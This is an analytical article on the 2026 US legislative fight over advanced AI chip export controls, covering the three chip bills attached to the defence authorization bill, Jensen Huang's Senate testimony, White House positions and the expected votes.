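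The concern about trust is reasonable, but customers who dislike an American tracking rule may dislike export licensing more. Under BIS's November rule, most buyers in Malaysia and four other countries can get advanced chips only under licence. The June text would have Commerce recommend looser export rules for countries whose chips carried security mechanisms. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026) urged the House committee to support the bill, and Cotton has argued that better security would let the United States sell its technology more widely. But Commerce would not have to follow its recommendations, so a Malaysian company might be tracked without getting easier licences.

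A chip's rough location is not very private, since most large data centres are hard to hide. The optional record of users is more sensitive. A German bank might not want Washington to know how many AI chips it has, and a hacker who stole the record would learn where the world's AI computing is. The June text would apply ECRA's confidentiality rules, which protect companies' information from public disclosure, and direct Commerce to take foreign privacy laws into account. It sets no limit on how long Commerce could keep the record.

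Nobody has published a convincing estimate of the cost of location checks, but it should be small for a large data centre. At the cost per chip of ByteDance's project, the 8,000 B200s in Johor would cost about $550 million. A hypothetical $200,000 audit would add less than 0.04% to that. The burden could be heavier for a university that owned eight chips, because the bill has no minimum size. Commerce could let such buyers use a cheaper method.

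Nvidia might also lose customers to a foreign chipmaker that did not track its products. The June text would let Commerce waive the requirements, but only after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. Commerce would have to find that the mechanisms unduly burdened American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and show that its other powers had not dealt with the problem of untracked foreign chips. Huawei would probably have to sell a lot of AI chips abroad before Commerce could make that case.

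## The defence bill, the hearing and the chances of passage

House Republicans published a negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December 2026, five days after Jensen Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee. The bill would ban sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, as the AI OVERWATCH Act would, and cap sales of weaker ones. Both chambers still had to vote on it.

On 3 December, Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, cleared one of the last obstacles by agreeing to let negotiators attach three chip bills to the defence bill: AI OVERWATCH, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. He reportedly agreed shortly before the hearing began, so Huang's answers cannot explain his decision. The scandal that led to the hearing probably influenced him more.

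### How a measure gets into the defence bill, and how it gets out

The House and Senate armed services committees each write their own version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), and other members can propose amendments. In the House, the Rules Committee decides which amendments reach the floor, so Baumgartner, Mast and Huizenga sent their chip bills to the committee in June. In the Senate, the senior members who manage the debate usually combine dozens of amendments into one package, called the manager's amendment. Amendments in the package don't need separate votes.

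Negotiators then combine the two versions. Congress can set up a formal conference committee for this, but in recent years the leaders of the two armed services committees have usually settled the text in private and put it in a new bill. They seem to have done so again in 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is a new bill from Mike Rogers, the Alabama Republican who chairs the House committee. It also contains a water projects act and a forestry act, so adding a few sections on chips would not be unusual.

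Two other committees, House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking, handle export controls. By custom, negotiators ask those committees' senior members before adding anything from their field. The leaders of both chambers must also be willing to bring the result to a vote. These customs gave Scott something close to a veto over the chip bills, although he had no legal power to stop the rest of Congress from passing them.

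A provision is most vulnerable before the negotiators publish their text, because they can leave it out without a recorded vote and without anyone having to take responsibility. They can drop even a provision that appears in both chambers' bills. On 9 December, Anadolu's *US lawmakers set to drop controversial Israel defense integration plan* relayed a Washington Post report that negotiators were expected to remove a programme of defence cooperation with Israel that the House had passed and the Senate committee had approved.

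A provision is harder to remove once the bill's text is published. The Rules Committee can still change the text before the House votes, but if the Senate then alters anything, the House has to vote again, usually close to Christmas. A member who dislikes one section can vote against the whole bill, but few want to oppose the year's main military legislation over chip licences.

### What happened to the GAIN AI Act

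Nvidia had already escaped one chip provision this way. In 2025 Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren, who now lead the Senate's AI OVERWATCH bill, sponsored the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act. It would have made companies applying for licences to export advanced chips certify that American customers had priority, according to Baker Botts' *"America First" for AI Chips*. If a company in Texas and one in Shanghai both wanted the same chips, Nvidia would have had to supply the Texas company first.

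The Senate passed its defence bill with this provision on 9 October 2025. Banks kept working on the wording, and two weeks later he said "we've made it stronger in a lot of ways", as Bloomberg Government's *Senator Bucking Nvidia Opposition Tightens AI Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported. Nvidia argued that the Act addressed a nonexistent problem, because the company never made American customers wait in order to supply others. Microsoft, a major buyer of Nvidia chips, supported the Act. White House officials urged Congress to leave it out of the defence bill.

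On 3 December 2025, Huang met Trump and then spoke privately with the Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee. He told reporters that the Act would harm the United States. Four days later, the negotiators published their text without the Act. The House had not put the Act in its own defence bill, so it gave up nothing it had voted for when the Act was removed.

Nvidia's lobbying clearly helped, but its effect is hard to measure because the White House wanted the same result. The day after the text came out, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China. A law that gave every American customer priority over every Chinese one could have interfered with those sales.

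Part of the idea survived as regulation. BIS's January 2026 H200 rule required applicants to certify that American customers would not wait longer for their orders. This was a weaker version of the main protection in the statute Banks and Warren had sought, and BIS could remove it at any time.

### From the July package to the scandal

All three chip bills were in the Senate's planned manager's amendment by 15 July 2026, according to a news report reposted by the Office of Senator Banks (2026). Banks announced that he had secured AI OVERWATCH in the Senate's defence bill. This was a little premature, because the Senate could not adopt the amendment without debating the bill, and Democrats had voted the day before against starting debate. They opposed the war with Iran and the bill's cost.

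The Senate had still not passed its defence bill in the autumn. Cooper and Burke (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, therefore had to use the Senate committee's version when they compared the two chambers' bills on 15 October in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*. This left the three chip bills in a weaker formal position in the Senate than GAIN AI a year earlier, when the full Senate had passed it. Their chances depended mainly on what party leaders and committee chairs would accept in private.

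The July report described significant opposition in the technology industry to all three bills, with lobbying that differed for each. The bills affect companies differently. AI OVERWATCH mainly threatens Nvidia and AMD, while the MATCH Act might even help American toolmakers at the expense of ASML and Tokyo Electron. With such varied interests, the industry may struggle to offer Congress one set of changes.

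According to Mills, Nvidia and AMD asked the Trump administration in September to remove or soften the chip provisions. Going to the administration made sense after 2025. Republican leaders rarely want to send a Republican president a defence bill with provisions he strongly opposes, so one White House objection could be more effective than dozens of meetings with individual members.

Opponents of the bills did not give up. On 17 November, Tiahrt published his appeal for a defence bill without chip provisions. But it was harder to argue that Congress should trust the industry while prosecutors were investigating one of Nvidia's former cloud partners.

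Huang's return on 23 November made matters worse for the company. The board, citing advice from senior levels of the US government, said his return posed no risk to national security. Senator John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, asked, "Based on what?" Lawmakers from both parties said the decision made tighter controls more urgent, according to VoteWiser's *Jensen Huang faces Senate hearing as both parties attack his return*, a repost of an article in The Next Web. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, said the administration's involvement showed that Congress had to act.

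House Democrats called the same day for strong chip provisions in the defence bill, according to *House Democrats Make Their First Move To Shut Down Trump’s Nvidia Corruption* (Jones and Easley, 2026), an article in a newsletter hostile to Trump. Members of both parties were still making such calls six days later, when Nash (2026) wrote *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*.

Some of these people already supported tighter chip controls before the scandal. Schumer was an original cosponsor of the Senate's MATCH bill in April, and Brian Mast, who said that Huang still owed Congress answers under oath, leads AI OVERWATCH in the House. The scandal made the issue more urgent for them, but a better test of its influence is whether it won over anyone who had been holding back.

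### The hearing on 3 December

Huang was the only witness, according to the Senate Banking Committee's official hearing notice, *Protecting America’s AI Advantage*. Two days earlier, he had answered House members' questions behind closed doors for more than eleven hours. This time he testified under oath, in public and on camera, exactly a year after his private meeting with the committee's Republicans.

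Scott did not name any of the bills in his opening statement, but he described the problems they address (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He said that members of both parties had raised concerns about smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and "remote access workarounds", and that Chinese developers were reportedly using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. If advanced chips were going to China, he said, "that door must be slammed shut."

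Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, was more interested in how Huang had increased Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security, and "why our government let him do that", than in his private life. She accused him of repeatedly lying to the public and investors to justify selling chips to China. She backs all three bills that Scott had agreed to attach.

Huang gave supporters of the legislation their most useful admission when he told Scott he believed, "regretfully", that smugglers were taking computers containing Nvidia's chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). In May 2025 he had told reporters that there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. At the hearing he still maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls, and said it was strengthening its safeguards.

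This admission most strengthens the case for the Chip Security Act, because if chips are disappearing from legal buyers' data centres, there is a clear reason to check regularly where they are. It adds less to the case for AI OVERWATCH, because sending a Blackwell chip to China without a licence is already a crime. It has almost nothing to do with the MATCH Act, because lithography machines are the size of a bus and can't be smuggled the way chips can.

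Huang also said he supported export controls. Banks challenged him on this with good reason, because Nvidia had fought Banks's GAIN AI Act in 2025 and, about two months before the hearing, had asked the administration to weaken AI OVERWATCH. A company can sincerely support existing controls while opposing new ones, but then its support gives Congress little evidence about whether the new ones are a good idea.

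Huang's main argument for selling to China is that Chinese companies might then build their products on Nvidia's technology, which would give the United States a competitive advantage. Scott described this argument in a Fox News interview on 7 December, according to EconoTimes' *Scott Seeks Nvidia Board Testimony as Lawmakers Examine How Chips Reached China* (2026). It does not seem to have persuaded him, since he said in the same interview that he wanted to make exports to China more difficult, put tracking equipment on advanced chips, and oversee access in Southeast Asia more closely.

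Other senators focused on whether they could believe Huang. Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, suggested that his mistakes came from arrogance rather than naivety. Pete Ricketts, who leads the Senate's MATCH bill, questioned his credibility and urged the committee to subpoena Nvidia board members.

Huang also disclosed that Trump had called him twice while he was out of his job, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure the board about his return. The same administration decides whether Nvidia gets its export licences, though it is not illegal for a president to want a particular person to run a company. The disclosures gave members who already thought Nvidia was too close to its regulators another reason to put the limits in a statute.

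### How much the testimony changed

Just before noon on the day of the hearing, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed a Politico report that Scott had signalled support for the chip bills "for the first time". Faisal wrote that Scott's approval was the last one needed, because House and Senate leaders had already agreed to add the bills to the defence bill.

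The scandal is the most likely reason for the change. The Senate's Chip Security bill had been before Scott's committee since 2025 and the other two since April 2026, but he did not publicly support them until three weeks after Huang resigned. During those weeks, senior Republicans asked why the White House was helping Huang to return. It had become awkward for a Republican chairman to be the one keeping the bills out of the defence package.

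The effect of the scheduled hearing is harder to judge. A chairman about to question Huang on television could expect people to ask what he intended to do about the smuggling, and Scott was certainly preparing to look tough. Williams and Cirrone (2026) reported in *Sen Tim Scott orders Nvidia to preserve records in China chip investigation* that, before the hearing, he had ordered Nvidia to preserve records about alleged diversion, its internal export reviews and its contacts with the Justice Department, with a deadline of 10 December. But the negotiators hoped to release their text within days, so he would have had to decide at about that time even without the hearing.

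Leaders' support may have even less to do with the hearing. Faisal did not say when they had agreed to include the bills. The scandal may have created the deal if they agreed in late November, but it only protected an existing one if they agreed in October. The scandal alone is unlikely to explain the support for the bills, since all three were in the July package and had considerable support before most people had heard of Megaspeed.

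Huang's testimony could still have changed the outcome in the five days before the text came out by persuading a few senators to ask for the ban's removal, as his private meetings may have done in 2025. There is no sign that it did. The hearing's main effect on AI OVERWATCH may have been that Nvidia lost its last good opportunity to stop it.

Banks later said the hearing had made the case for passing the legislation, but he had introduced his bill seven months earlier, so his opinion is weak evidence that the hearing changed anyone's mind. According to IO+, Senator Ruben Gallego still thought the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027, though he expected enough political support to keep restricting China's access to advanced chip technology. His reservations were therefore about the bill's drafting, which Huang's testimony could not have fixed.

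### Where the White House and the House stood

The White House helped defeat GAIN AI in 2025, and its AI adviser criticised AI OVERWATCH early in 2026. Its later actions have been mixed. In November it had its officials write a rule against renting chips to Chinese companies, but that month Trump also pressed Nvidia's board to bring back the chief executive who had lobbied hardest against such limits. Lawmakers were still seeking Trump's approval of the chip provisions in early December, the Washington Sun reported.

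The 18-month limit, and Banks's argument that the bill only puts Trump's own policy into law, should make that approval easier to give. But Trump would still lose a concession he could offer Beijing, and presidents generally dislike giving up options, even ones they don't plan to use.

Once both chambers had passed the bill, Trump could stop it only by vetoing the whole of the year's defence policy, including measures his own officials had asked for. He vetoed a defence bill once before, in December 2020, because he objected to the renaming of military bases and wanted Congress to repeal a law protecting internet companies. Congress overrode him by 322 votes to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. On the morning of the hearing, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggested that the president "may have no choice but to bargain."

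Bargaining would mostly have to happen before publication, while negotiators could still quietly change a number or add an exception. Some of the wording in the December text closely follows the administration's January rule, so it looks like the result of such a bargain, or at least of an effort to avoid a fight.

The House has been more enthusiastic than the Senate. Its Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act without opposition, AI OVERWATCH by 42 votes to 2 and MATCH by 36 to 8. The larger opposition to MATCH suggests that it would be the easiest to give up if negotiators needed to drop something. House leaders had nevertheless agreed to all three by 3 December, and Democrats wanted the chip provisions for their own reasons.

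Those Democratic votes could matter because Republicans hold fewer than the 60 Senate seats needed to end debate. Democrats had already blocked the defence bill once, over its cost and Iran. Strong limits on Nvidia would give some of them a reason to accept a bill they otherwise disliked. A Republican leader might therefore think the chip provisions improve the bill's chances of passing, which was not clearly the case in 2025.

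| | GAIN AI Act, 2025 | The three chip bills, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the Senate | The full Senate passed it in the defence bill | In a planned package of amendments that had stalled |
| Position in the House | Not in the House's defence bill | Approved by the Foreign Affairs Committee |
| White House | Opposed | Earlier criticism of AI OVERWATCH; lawmakers sought Trump's approval |
| Huang on 3 December | Met Trump and Republican senators in private | Testified in public, under oath |
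| Negotiators' text | Left it out | Bans sales of the most advanced chips to China |

### The December text and the votes ahead

The 8 December text would require the Commerce Department to refuse every licence to export the most advanced chips to companies located or registered in countries of concern, according to *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026) by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. Those countries include China, Russia, Belarus, Iran and North Korea. The April version of AI OVERWATCH did not name Belarus, though officials could have added it.

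For other covered chips, total shipments to China and Macau could not exceed 50% of shipments to customers for use in the United States. BIS's January rule sets almost the same limit, so this part of the bill would change little at first. But BIS could no longer raise the limit to 80% just by publishing a new rule.

The limit could vary greatly depending on how Commerce counts the chips. Suppose Nvidia ships 200,000 H200s and 4 million Blackwell chips to American customers. (Both numbers are invented.) If the limit applies to each product separately, as in the January rule, Nvidia could send China 100,000 H200s. If it applies to all covered chips together, and Blackwell chips count towards the American total, Nvidia could send China 2.1 million. The second reading would put almost no limit on sales of an older chip that few Americans still buy. The choice has no practical effect for now,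 because Nvidia has stopped these shipments.

RIA Novosti described only these limits on chip sales, so its report leaves unclear whether the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act survived the negotiations, how long the ban would last, and what happened to Senator McCormick's language on remote access. The day before the text came out, Scott was confident about all three bills and said on Fox News that they could pass in December. Gallego had been more doubtful about MATCH. The Dutch trade minister had arranged to be in Washington on 9 and 10 December to argue against MATCH, but that was late to ask for changes if the published text already included it.

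In 2025 the House passed the negotiated defence bill three days after publication, the Senate passed it a week later, and Trump signed it the next day. The same intervals in 2026 would put the House vote on 11 December, the Senate vote on 18 December and the signature on 19 December. Any of these dates could slip, particularly if Democrats held up the bill over Iran again. But Congress has finished a defence bill every year for more than half a century, often in its last few working days of the year.

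On that schedule, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would appear before the Banking Committee on 17 December, a day before the final vote. The committee has authorised a subpoena in case he does not come voluntarily. Scott has also called for testimony from Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, and for a review of Nvidia's correspondence with the department.

Lutnick's answers would probably come too late to change the text, but they could affect how his department applies the law. It would decide which licences to approve for older chips and, if the other two bills are in the package, how to check chips' locations and whether the Dutch had done enough. Senators could ask him for public commitments on each of these decisions. The commitments would not be legally binding, but if he broke one, he would have to explain himself to the same committee.

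Any of the bills left out of the defence bill would have to pass some other way before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, or it would expire. That includes RASA, which the House has already passed. The delay until next year that Gallego described would require the MATCH Act's sponsors to reintroduce it in a Congress with different members and take it through the committees again.
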